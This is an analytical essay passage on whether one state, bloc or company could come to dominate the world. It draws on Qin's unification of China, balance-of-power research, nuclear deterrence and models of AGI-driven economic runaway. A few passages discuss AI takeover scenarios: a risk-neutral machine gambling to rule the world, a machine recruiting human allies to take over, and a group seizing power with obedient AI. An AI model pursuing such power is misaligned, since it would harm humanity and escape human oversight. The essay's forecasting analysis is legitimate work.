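There are also physical and political reasons why growth might stop. Many of the record-breaking empires grew by absorbing thinly populated land, and Taagepera observes that states have now divided up all such land except Antarctica. A new record would require taking land from another state or merging with one. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the 2024 book, wished it had discussed the norm against taking territory by force, which has been in place since 1945. He writes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown much since then, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. The norm could collapse, but anyone who extends the old trend through the next few centuries is assuming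 either that it will or that states will start to merge willingly on a scale never seen before.

### One planet, one history

A trend is more convincing if it has repeated in separate places. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) used 289 archaeological traditions from around the world to project future political integration. These cases are not independent, because societies conquer, copy and descend from one another. Taagepera gives the example of light cavalry, which changed the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC and in China some 400 years later.

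The Americas come closest to a second, independent test of whether political units tend to grow. States arose in Peru and Central America with almost no contact with the Old World, though about 4,000 years later than in Egypt, and by 1527 the Inca empire covered 2 million square kilometres. This is good evidence that villages tend to grow into states and empires under the right conditions, but it is not evidence about whether empires go on to form a single world order, because neither hemisphere had come under one ruler by the time the two came into regular contact.

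Carneiro's theory of how states begin gives some support to the extrapolation. In Amazonia, villagers who lost a war could move and plant manioc elsewhere. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea hemmed the losers in, so they had to submit, and villages combined into chiefdoms and then kingdoms. Carneiro found the same pattern on islands such as Crete, which had a state by about 2000 BC, when mainland Europe had none. The Earth is now enclosed in much the same way, since there is no unclaimed land for the losers to flee to. But Carneiro adds that Sicily and Sardinia took much longer to unify than Crete because they were larger. His theory explains why small enclosed places unite quickly, but it does not establish that the whole planet will unite.

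### From conquest to treaty

Bostrom's list combines two kinds of growth in one series, which makes the trend look longer than it is. When a chiefdom absorbed a village or an empire absorbed a kingdom, the smaller unit lost its power to refuse. Carneiro attributes this growth to war and told an interviewer that "societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty". The organisations at the end of the list grew out of treaties, and the states that joined them kept their armies and usually their right to leave.

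Neither series on its own clearly leads to a singleton. Growth by conquest went on for several thousand years but has nearly stopped. Growth by treaty continues, but most of it has happened since the nineteenth century, and it has not yet produced a worldwide body that can overrule its strongest members. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, another paper from Riverside, considers a third path, in which each leading power is larger than the one before. It concludes that this path has "hit a wall" because no existing state is large enough to take over from a declining United States.

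Carneiro's "never" is probably too strong, given the few peaceful mergers that Gleditsch mentions. He was more careful in his 1970 paper, where he argued, in a passage quoted in *Sociocultural Systems*, that independent units give up their sovereignty only when overriding outside pressure forces them to. If he was right, the last merger is a special case, because the final two states could not unite for fear of a third, as two of today's 200 states could. They would need a different reason to unite, such as the defeat of one by the other or a common danger that is not a rival state.

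This last step can easily be overlooked in statistics about size. If one state held 95% of the world's land, the effective number would be about 1.1 and the trend would look complete on a graph, even if the other 5% belonged to a rival that the larger state could not overrule.

### No state has ever ruled everyone

Assadi contrasts this trend with the simpler observation that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. Political units have grown enormously, but many have always competed with one another. Someone who extrapolates from that competition, instead of from the growth in size, will expect it to continue.

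He replies that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems, so the absence of one is weak evidence about a future in which someone does. For example, an Egyptian pharaoh's failure to govern Peru isn't evidence that world states are unstable, because he didn't know Peru existed.

This reply works well for the ancient world and less well for the recent past. Taagepera and Nemčok connect the growth of the largest states with the speed of messages, and the telegraph removed most of the delay in the nineteenth century. If slow communication had been the main obstacle, the largest state should have kept growing once a government could send a message to the other side of the world within hours. Britain's empire did grow for a few decades, but it then broke up, even though governments by that time also had radio and aircraft.

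Some other means may still have been missing, such as a way to disarm a rival without being destroyed in return, or a way to watch a whole population cheaply. If so, Assadi's observation does not count against the hypothesis, but the trend also supports it much less than it seemed to. States would grow into a single world order only if someone acquired those means before their rivals did, or if the rivals agreed to share them.

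## When has one state conquered all its rivals?

No state has conquered the world, but a few have conquered every major rival in their own region. For most of history, distant regions had little military contact, so each region can be treated as a small-scale test of whether conquest tends to leave a single power. The clearest success was Qin, a kingdom in western China that had conquered the other six Warring States by 221 BC. Every attempt to conquer all rivals in Europe after the fall of Rome failed.

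According to balance-of-power theory, attempts to conquer all rivals should normally fail. States have no common superior to protect them, so when one threatens to become overwhelmingly strong, the others should act to stop it. They can build up their own capabilities ("internal balancing") or form alliances ("external balancing") (McCallion, 2024, *Grand Strategy*). Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist most closely associated with the theory, held that a disrupted balance would always return in one way or another. If he was right, conquest is a poor route to a singleton, because each step towards domination provokes more resistance.

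Distance should also help the defenders. The economist Kenneth Boulding described a *loss-of-strength gradient*, the rate at which a state's power declines as it operates farther from home. In a simple version, a state of strength *A* loses *c* units of strength for each unit of distance it has to cover. It can defeat a state of strength *B* at a distance *D* only if

*A* > *B* + *cD*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 60 and *D* is 10. If *c* is 5, the attacker arrives with a strength of 50 and loses. If *c* is 2, it arrives with 80 and wins.

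### How Qin absorbed six rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed, because rivals combined against them or they overreached.

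Qin at first seemed an unlikely conqueror. It fought mainly in self-defence, and between 419 and 385 BC it lost strategic land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 BC it began reforms, many of them copied from Wei but applied more thoroughly. It replaced nobles in the administration with officials chosen on merit. A hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages let the court reach individual households. Qin gave land to all registered men, taxed most of what they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers could earn land, honours and servants by winning, and faced torture or death for desertion.

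These reforms gave Qin the means to attack. Of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, Qin had started only 11. It started 51 of the next 95 and won 47 of those. It also overcame the problem of distance by seizing nearby land and using it as a base for the next advance. In the inequality above, each conquest reduced *D*, and increased *A* once Qin could tax and conscript the new population.

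From the 330s BC, some diplomats urged the weaker states to unite against Qin, a strategy known as *hezong*. But Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three won only indecisive victories. Qin's targets also attacked one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. It wasn't obvious that Qin was the state to fear, because Qi was at least as threatening until an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. By then, most of the other states were too weak to catch up with Qin.

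Qin used deception and bribery to divide and weaken its enemies. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allies and each was stronger than Qin, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* (about 300 kilometres) of territory to break the alliance. Chu accepted but received only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice, losing both times, and Qi did not intervene. Later, after Zhao had held off a Qin invasion for two years, Qin bribed Zhao's officials to have the commander dismissed, and in 260 BC it crushed Zhao's army. In 247 BC, Qin used bribery again to have the general who led the last effective alliance against it removed.

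By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the system's territory. Hui thinks the other six states could no longer match it even together, but that the alliance's victory in 247 BC suggests the outcome may have stayed open for another decade. In 236 BC, Qin switched from taking territory gradually to conquering rapidly. Han fell in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

The six states all wanted to survive, but they did not cooperate because each preferred to leave the fighting to the others. Suppose each state values its survival at 100, and each state that joins an alliance reduces every state's risk of conquest by ten percentage points but loses 15 by joining. Each time a state joins, the six gain 60 in total, but the joining state gains only 10, which is less than the 15 it loses. This is a *collective-action problem*, and Qin made it worse by offering land or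 peace to any state that stayed out.

### Why nobody did the same in Europe

The Habsburg emperor Charles V, in the sixteenth century, came closer than anyone else since Rome to ruling most of Europe. But his lands came more from marriages and inheritance than from conquest, and he ruled them as separate kingdoms and divided them when he abdicated. Louis XIV and Napoleon both fought their way towards dominance, but coalitions defeated them.

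Hui argues that Europe's would-be conquerors failed because of their own weakness as well as their rivals' balancing. The kings of France and the Habsburgs built large armies by hiring mercenaries, and paid for them by borrowing and by selling public offices. She calls these methods "self-weakening expedients". Borrowing and selling offices raised money quickly but gave up future revenue. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, and even victorious states could seldom hold the territory they had taken.

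The French Revolution ended many of these practices and introduced conscription, direct rule and national taxation, much as Qin had done. Napoleon nearly succeeded, but he depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops he led into Russia in 1812. King Zheng of Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu from Qin's population alone, even though all the Warring States together had only about 20 million people and France had about 25 million. Napoleon's allies could change sides, and Britain had the money to tempt them. His power also grew so suddenly that the danger was obvious, whereas for decades Qin's growth had not seemed exceptional.

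The historian Yuri Pines, in *Serving All-under-Heaven* (2024), describes the Warring States as large territorial states that were growing apart politically and culturally, much as European states did before they became nations. This counts against another common explanation of China's unification, that China was already one nation and only needed a ruler. Hui (2005), in her book comparing China and Europe, rejects the idea that China was bound to unify or Europe to stay divided.

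Her account is convincing on how Qin won, but less so on why China and Europe differed. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Reform and deceit also cannot be the whole explanation, since other Warring States tried both.

### The fractured-land model

The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the idea that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China's land was easier to unite. One objection is that more than 37% of modern China counts as mountainous, compared with little more than 10% of Europe. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) used a computer simulation to test whether geography could still have led China to unite and Europe to stay divided.

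The simulation divides the world's land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in 500 rounds of five years.

In each round, a cell may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile cells do so more often because they are more tempting to take. If the two cells belong to different states, *i* and *j*, state *i* wins with probability

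*π* = *Y*ᵢ / ((*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ)(1 + *g*)),

where *Y* is the total farm productivity of each state and *g* measures how far rough terrain, heat or cold hinders conquest in the harder of the two cells. On easy ground, *g* is zero, and a state with 60 units of productivity beats one with 40 in 60% of wars. In very rugged country, *g* is about 2. The same state then wins only 20% of the time and loses 13%, and the other two-thirds of wars end in stalemate.

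The winner takes only the disputed cell. Border cells can also secede, and are more likely to in difficult terrain or if they belong to a state with a long frontier. Wars across the sea are rare and can occur only over distances of up to about 330 kilometres.

The economists measured unification with the Herfindahl index, which is one divided by Taagepera's effective number of states. Averaged over 30 runs, the index for China approached 1, meaning a single state. For Europe it was still about 0.2 at the end, equivalent to five states of equal size. The economists then removed parts of the geography to see which ones caused the difference.

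| Removed from the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| Effects of heat and cold | China unifies first, and Europe unifies more than before |
| All obstacles of terrain, climate and sea | China unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Differences in farm productivity | Almost the same as with nothing removed |
| Both obstacles and productivity differences | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

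Either terrain or the location of good farmland is therefore enough to make China unify first. The objection about mountains fails because their position matters more than their number. Europe's ranges separate several regions of similar size, such as Spain, Italy and France, each of which could support a strong state. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, leaving a large, fertile northern plain from which one state could overpower the rest.

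The model fits Qin itself less well. In the basic version, every unification of China begins on one of three connected plains east of Qin's homeland. Qin's home region produces a unifier only after the economists add the effects of the nearby steppe and of loess, a soft soil that is easy to farm. The index for China also does not pass one-half until about AD 500, seven centuries after Qin's victory. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that much of southern China lay outside imperial control for centuries after 221 BC.

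Their model is better at explaining why China kept reuniting. It was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911. Luck and cunning might explain one unification, but they are a poor explanation for so many. Geography may not be the only cause, though. Hui points out that the bureaucracy Qin left behind made it easier for the Han dynasty to rebuild the empire, and Qin had also standardised the Chinese script.

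States in the simulation cannot form alliances, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that allowing alliances would strengthen their result. They argue, plausibly, that Europe had several centres that could anchor a coalition, whereas once one state held northern China, resistance looked hopeless and its neighbours had reason to side with it.

The historian Walter Scheidel examines the same contrast, starting from Rome, in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He observes that after Rome fell, Europe consisted of "multiple states that did not dramatically differ in terms of capabilities", so no state had the kind of lead Rome once had. Rome had started on the edge of the older state system of the eastern Mediterranean, was unusually warlike, and had drawn other Italian cities into its alliances. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also conclude that Rome's rise probably depended on unusual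 circumstances.

Scheidel adds that political division stopped any one ruler from shutting down innovation, and that military competition encouraged new institutions. Europe's states never permanently conquered one another, but several built empires overseas. States held in check by a balance of power within their own region may therefore still conquer territory outside it.

### How often balancing has failed

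China and Europe are only two cases, and balance-of-power theory grew out of the European one. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines systems of states outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), by three members of the same team, presents the evidence at greater length. The cases are the Middle East under pressure from Assyria (900–600 BC), the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, India from about 600 to 232 BC, China up to 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

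The researchers' rules for classifying the evidence do not make either side right by definition. States form a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. An action counts as balancing only if it is meant to check a power that might dominate the whole system, so an alliance with that power against a local enemy does not count. The researchers class a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if some independent states remain.

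Waltz claimed that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In these cases, Kaufman and colleagues found the opposite "over and over again". They suggest several reasons besides the collective-action problem. States disagreed about who was the main threat. Some preferred to join the winner for a share of the spoils. Reforms that would have strengthened a threatened state often hurt powerful people inside it, who resisted them.

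In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon also writes that the evidence in four books he reviewed contradicts the stronger forms of the theory. The United States is a more recent example. Kaufman and colleagues noted in 2007 that no military alliance had formed against it, although it had been the dominant power since the end of the Cold War.

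This is good evidence that balancing is unreliable, but weaker evidence that conquest tends to produce a single ruler. Dominating *most* of a system falls far short of a singleton. China under the Ming dynasty was overlord of Korea without governing it. Even Rome, the standard example of an empire that dominated its whole system, had to coexist with the Parthian empire and the German tribes. Qin eliminated its six rivals, but peoples to the north and south remained outside its rule, and its attempts to expand in several directions helped bring down the dynasty by 206 BC.

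### From a region to the planet

In one respect, the whole planet would be easier to conquer than a region, because no new rivals could arrive from outside. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's balance of power survived because new states from its edges, such as Russia and later the United States, kept joining in. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a general process, in which an expanding empire puts pressure on the tribes beyond its borders, giving them a reason to form their own states. A power that had subdued every state on Earth would have no such borders, unless there were independent colonies in space, though rebellion could still create new rivals.

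Surprises could still come from within the system. Assadi points out that someone in AD 600 asking whether one state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. Qin was a similar surprise. A list of today's strongest states may therefore leave out a future conqueror or the power that stops one.

Technology has reduced the obstacle of distance more than any other. The Hellespont and the Aegean hindered Persia's advance into Greece, but the Romans later used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route. Kaufman and colleagues find no consistent effect of geography across their cases, partly because its effect depends on the technology of the time. This does not contradict the fractured-land model, which holds military technology constant for 2,500 years, but it makes the model a poor guide to a world with aircraft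 and missiles. Today, *c* in the inequality above is close to zero for a missile but still substantial for an army that has to be supplied and relieved on another continent.

Occupation may be harder now than it was for Qin. Hui argues that Qin could absorb its rivals whole because they already had working bureaucracies, which it turned into prefectures and counties. It also killed many defeated soldiers so that its enemies could not recover. Napoleon could not treat the countries he defeated that way because he needed them as allies. Disbanded Spanish troops went on to fight a guerrilla war against him. Since then, nationalism has spread across the world. The political scientist Robert Jackson attributes the end of the European colonial empires partly to nationalism and partly to international acceptance of nations' right to govern themselves.

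Some scholars, including Stephen Brooks, argue that modern conquests cost more to hold than they yield, while Peter Liberman argues the reverse. This matters because a state trying to conquer the whole world would need each victory to help supply the resources for the next, as Qin's did. If every new province needed more troops than it supplied, the state would stop expanding well before it reached its last rival.

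Technology could change this too. Better surveillance would make rebels easier to find, though rebels can also use new technology. More radically, Assadi suggests that AGI might one day do most useful work and enforce the law. A conqueror with such machines would not need the people it conquered as workers or police. Strikes and desertion would lose most of their effect, and conquest could benefit the conqueror even if the whole population was hostile.

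No ancient conqueror faced nuclear retaliation. Chu could lose half its territory to Qin without being able to do comparable damage in return. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even while losing the war, so it does not need to match the invader's strength or wait for allies who may never come. Nuclear-armed states therefore avoid much of the collective-action problem that ruined the alliances against Qin. Nuclear deterrence works best against outright invasion. A government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a single border district, so a patient attacker could try to take land in small pieces, as Qin did. But each seizure would risk nuclear retaliation, and the risk would rise as the victim came closer to losing everything.

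A way to block nuclear missiles would change this most directly. If only one nuclear power had it, Assadi thinks, that power might be able to conquer the world with its own nuclear weapons. If every country had it, the advantage might pass to the country with the strongest conventional forces.

The defence would have to be extremely good. If a state has *n* missiles left after a first strike, and each has an independent chance *r* of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

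1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the weaker state has 20 missiles and the defence stops 90% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%. Stopping 99% reduces that chance to 18%, but the weaker state could bring it back to 87% by building up to 200 missiles. It could also deliver a weapon another way, such as by ship or truck. A would-be conqueror would therefore need a near-perfect defence against every nuclear-armed state at once, before its rivals had time to respond.

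## Could a technological or economic lead give one power the whole world?

Qin needed more than a century of reform and war to remove its rivals, because it began as one strong state among several. A power with a large enough lead could avoid most of that struggle. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and asks whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could take over the world. His answer depends mainly on how fast the machine improves. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the runner-up would probably still be at the earlier stage, and the leader could stop it from catching up. If the same progress took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time.

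A power could also have a decisive advantage and not use it. In Katja Grace's reading group on the book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had atomic weapons. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany. A third thought that the United States would have refused a 50-50 gamble between ruling the world and being destroyed, but that a machine with no aversion to risk might accept it.

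The group also discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. They had better weapons, but disease also killed many of the defenders, and local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. One participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a machine trying to take over could find human allies in the same way, for example by advising one side in a war. If so, it would need a smaller lead than a comparison of the two sides' resources suggests.

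### Britain's industrial lead

The industrial revolution is the main precedent for one country pulling ahead of the others economically. Assadi writes that it raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned the country from a politically marginal one into a leading power in diplomacy and war. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a smaller rise, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Assadi gives no dates or source for his figures, so the two estimates may cover different years or compare national incomes differently.

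They also apply the precedent differently. Davidson starts with the United States at 25% of world output. He multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying the share itself would give 200%. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3 would give the United States about 73%. Assadi imagines a country rising from 15% to "say, 95%", an illustrative figure rather than a calculated one. By his figures, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose about 17-fold. The same increase in that ratio would take a country from 15% to about 76%, while reaching 95% would take an increase of more than a hundredfold.

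Both calculations assume that history would repeat on a similar scale, and Britain is a single case. Its rise took centuries, and it never produced close to half the world's output. Its inventions also spread to other countries, some of which overtook it. Assadi accepts that a future acceleration could happen in many countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

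He adds that a country could also pull ahead without its growth accelerating, if its rivals stopped growing. If two economies started out equal and only one grew, at 3% a year, it would account for 95% of their combined output in about a century.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Davidson's main argument is that after AGI, an economic lead might widen by itself. In recent history, growth has been roughly exponential. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same percentage rate, it will still be eight times as large in a hundred years.

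AGI could change this if it came with robots able to do physical work. Today a country can't turn extra income directly into adult workers, but with such robots it could spend that income on more machines that do the work of people. More output would then mean more labour, and so more output again. Davidson argues that this loop, added to the existing ones, would make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise over time. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, but Assadi points out that some conventional economic models allow for a massive acceleration if machines can do everything.

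In Davidson's simplest version, countries do not trade or copy one another's technology, and each one's output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. This is the curve that results when a country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so that an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose that two blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, and that *k* is 1/6000. The larger bloc then grows at 1% a year at first, and the smaller one at 0.67%.

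| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Both blocs follow the same curve, with the smaller one always 50 years behind. It reaches 60 units, for example, in year 50. A 50-year delay makes little difference while growth is slow, but a huge one once the larger bloc is doubling its output every year. Davidson gives a similar example with more realistic growth. At 3% a year, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

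The formula gives infinite output in year 100, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. The argument therefore works only if growth becomes very fast before it reaches its limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double about every two years for the leader to end up with more than 99% of the total. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology possible would let output double every few weeks.

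### Could the others keep up?

Trade is the first thing missing from this picture. If countries trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc rather than the size of each country in it. An America with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other countries combined if they traded with one another, so a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

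Davidson thinks that the United States or China could come to produce more than half of world output by being ahead in AI, much as Britain rose by industrialising first. He adds that the United States and its allies already produce more than half together, but his own rounded figures total only 50.5%: the United States has 25%, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. The bloc would fall below half if it lost even Australia, the smallest of these. An early lead in AI would give it a larger margin, but without that lead, each member could demand large concessions for staying.

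Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced computer chips takes many steps in different countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate the steps it lacked, including building the machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Davidson is not persuaded. He imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, but this would not change the leader's share, and the leader would soon recover if output was doubling every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead. His reply is reasonable if growth has already become very fast, but otherwise the loss could last for years, and voters might not accept it.

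The objection Davidson takes most seriously is *technological diffusion*. A leader has to discover new technologies, while the countries behind it can buy, copy or steal them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, partly by adopting what others had invented. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He points out that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power, made similar systems much easier to build.

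Ordinary commerce might spread the technology further. Suppose American companies had the best AI. To make the most of it, they would need factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are abroad. They would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and their AI would show German workers how to build advanced robots. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. America would lead in AI, but much of the new industry would be abroad.

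A government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose income and its country would be poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a ban would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which the United States in its present form is unlikely to make. He thinks a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might make the effort, and so might a group of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Existing controls on the export of AI chips are a first step towards such an allied effort.

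Finally, outgrowing the world might set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could prevent a split.

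His reply works better for a country than for an alliance, which is the case he considers most likely. An alliance whose members can leave is not a singleton. Even if it outgrew the rest of the world, it would become one only if its members formed a single authority or one of them dominated the others.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Much of this disagreement is about which of two forces is stronger, the feedback that widens a lead or the diffusion that closes it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares them in a model of a leading and a following bloc. He tracks three gaps between them:

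- technology quality, or how capable each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how widely each bloc's economy uses AI
- hardware capacity, or how much computing equipment each bloc has to run AI on

He adds a fourth gap, in other capital, for cases where investment responds slowly. He uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean that feedback among these gaps keeps widening them, so the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

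The basic mechanism needs only technology and deployment. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bz*

d*z*/d*t* = *cx* − *dz*.

Here *b* is how much a bloc learns from using AI, *c* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *d* is the rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself. The most important parameter, *a*, is negative if diffusion closes the technology gap and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

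The gaps close only if *a* is less than *d* and −*ad* is greater than *bc*. For example, if *a* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2, then −*ad* is 0.04. The gaps close if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, because *bc* is then 0.01, but widen if both are 0.3, because *bc* is then 0.09. A lead can therefore grow even if the technology spreads. If *a* is positive, −*ad* is negative and the gaps always widen.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower. If the leader spends its higher income on more chips and data centres, it can use AI more widely, learn more from doing so and earn still more.

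Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the blocs converged in about 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

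Those percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Every run with a positive *a* diverges, and he drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Because 62.5% of that range is positive, well over half of the runs were bound to diverge.

The top of the range for *a* is also a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from evidence that improvements in AI software have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. He assumes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of the progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lead after the follower had copied what it could. The last figure is an assumption about diffusion, which is the point in dispute.

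Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, *a* is positive only if the speed-up widens the gap between leader and follower. It might not, because a follower whose AI is only a few months behind would get much of the same help with its own research. But a delay of a few months could come to matter far more, for the same reason as Davidson's 14 years. If capabilities doubled every month, a leader six months ahead would have 64 times the follower's capabilities.

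Readers can adjust his results for other views of how likely a positive *a* is. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, so roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought *a* had a 20% chance of being positive, and accepted the rest of the model, should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, compared with about 50% in his runs.

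Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still respond once the leader was five times as rich, by modelling a policy that restricted the leader's access to computing power and slowed its research. If AI progress was self-reinforcing, even the strong version of the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Without self-reinforcing progress, it did so in 93%. Acting earlier helped whether or not progress was self-reinforcing. But Sytsma leaves out alliances and institutional responses, and he assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people can keep it under control. He also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap in some runs would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

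### Could a single company do it?

A company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily keep its technology secret, but it would start with far fewer resources. Davidson describes how a company might still outgrow the world. It would first need to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to use that monopoly to gain more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, before a competitor caught up.

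The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months left before losing its monopoly, its equipment would have to reproduce itself every month to exceed that total, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years. He later decided this was too pessimistic, because the company might have much more capable AI when it started building. He still considers the outcome unlikely.

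Paul Christiano argued in Grace's reading group that a project with a budget of $1 billion would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He could imagine a company going from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90% if the resources it happened to own became far more valuable overnight, but he thought such an abrupt and unexpected change was not very likely.

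Christiano also thought that a dominant company would be more likely to have its property seized than to conquer anyone. A company depends on a state to protect what it owns, and that state would have a strong reason to intervene before the company became stronger than its army. If the state took over the company's AI, the state would gain the lead.

### Resources in space

A country could also grow by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The largest of these is sunlight, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected most of the rest would have an enormous advantage over any country that stayed on Earth.

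A lead on Earth might not turn into a monopoly in space, though. A country with 60% of world output might be able to build 60% of the spacecraft and claim 60% of the resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Davidson therefore thinks the crucial question is whether the contest is winner-takes-all, and he leaves it open. It might be if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if early arrivals could use what they found to expand much faster. Other countries would also see the danger and might use force to prevent a monopoly, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

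If each country could only claim resources in space in proportion to its economic output, a contest for space couldn't create a lead, but it could preserve one. Suppose one country had reached 90% of world output because it had better technology. When it reached the limits of what technology can do, the others would catch up and its share would fall. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, its larger share would no longer depend on better technology.

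### Openings after a multipolar start

If several powers developed advanced AI at around the same time, there might be no singleton at first. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of Grace's reading guide, Robin Hanson is perhaps the most prominent defender of the view that this is the more likely outcome. Bostrom accepts that it could happen but describes ways a singleton might still form afterwards.

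Even if rivals stay level through one technological transition, a second could give one of them a decisive lead. The first advanced machine minds might be *emulations*, which are detailed software copies of human brains. If many countries had emulations, none would have such a lead. But the emulations might then invent artificial minds much more capable than themselves, and this second transition could be quicker than the first and leave one power far ahead.

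Copied minds might also form much larger and more loyal organisations than people can. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. He calls them *superorganisms*, by analogy with ant colonies.

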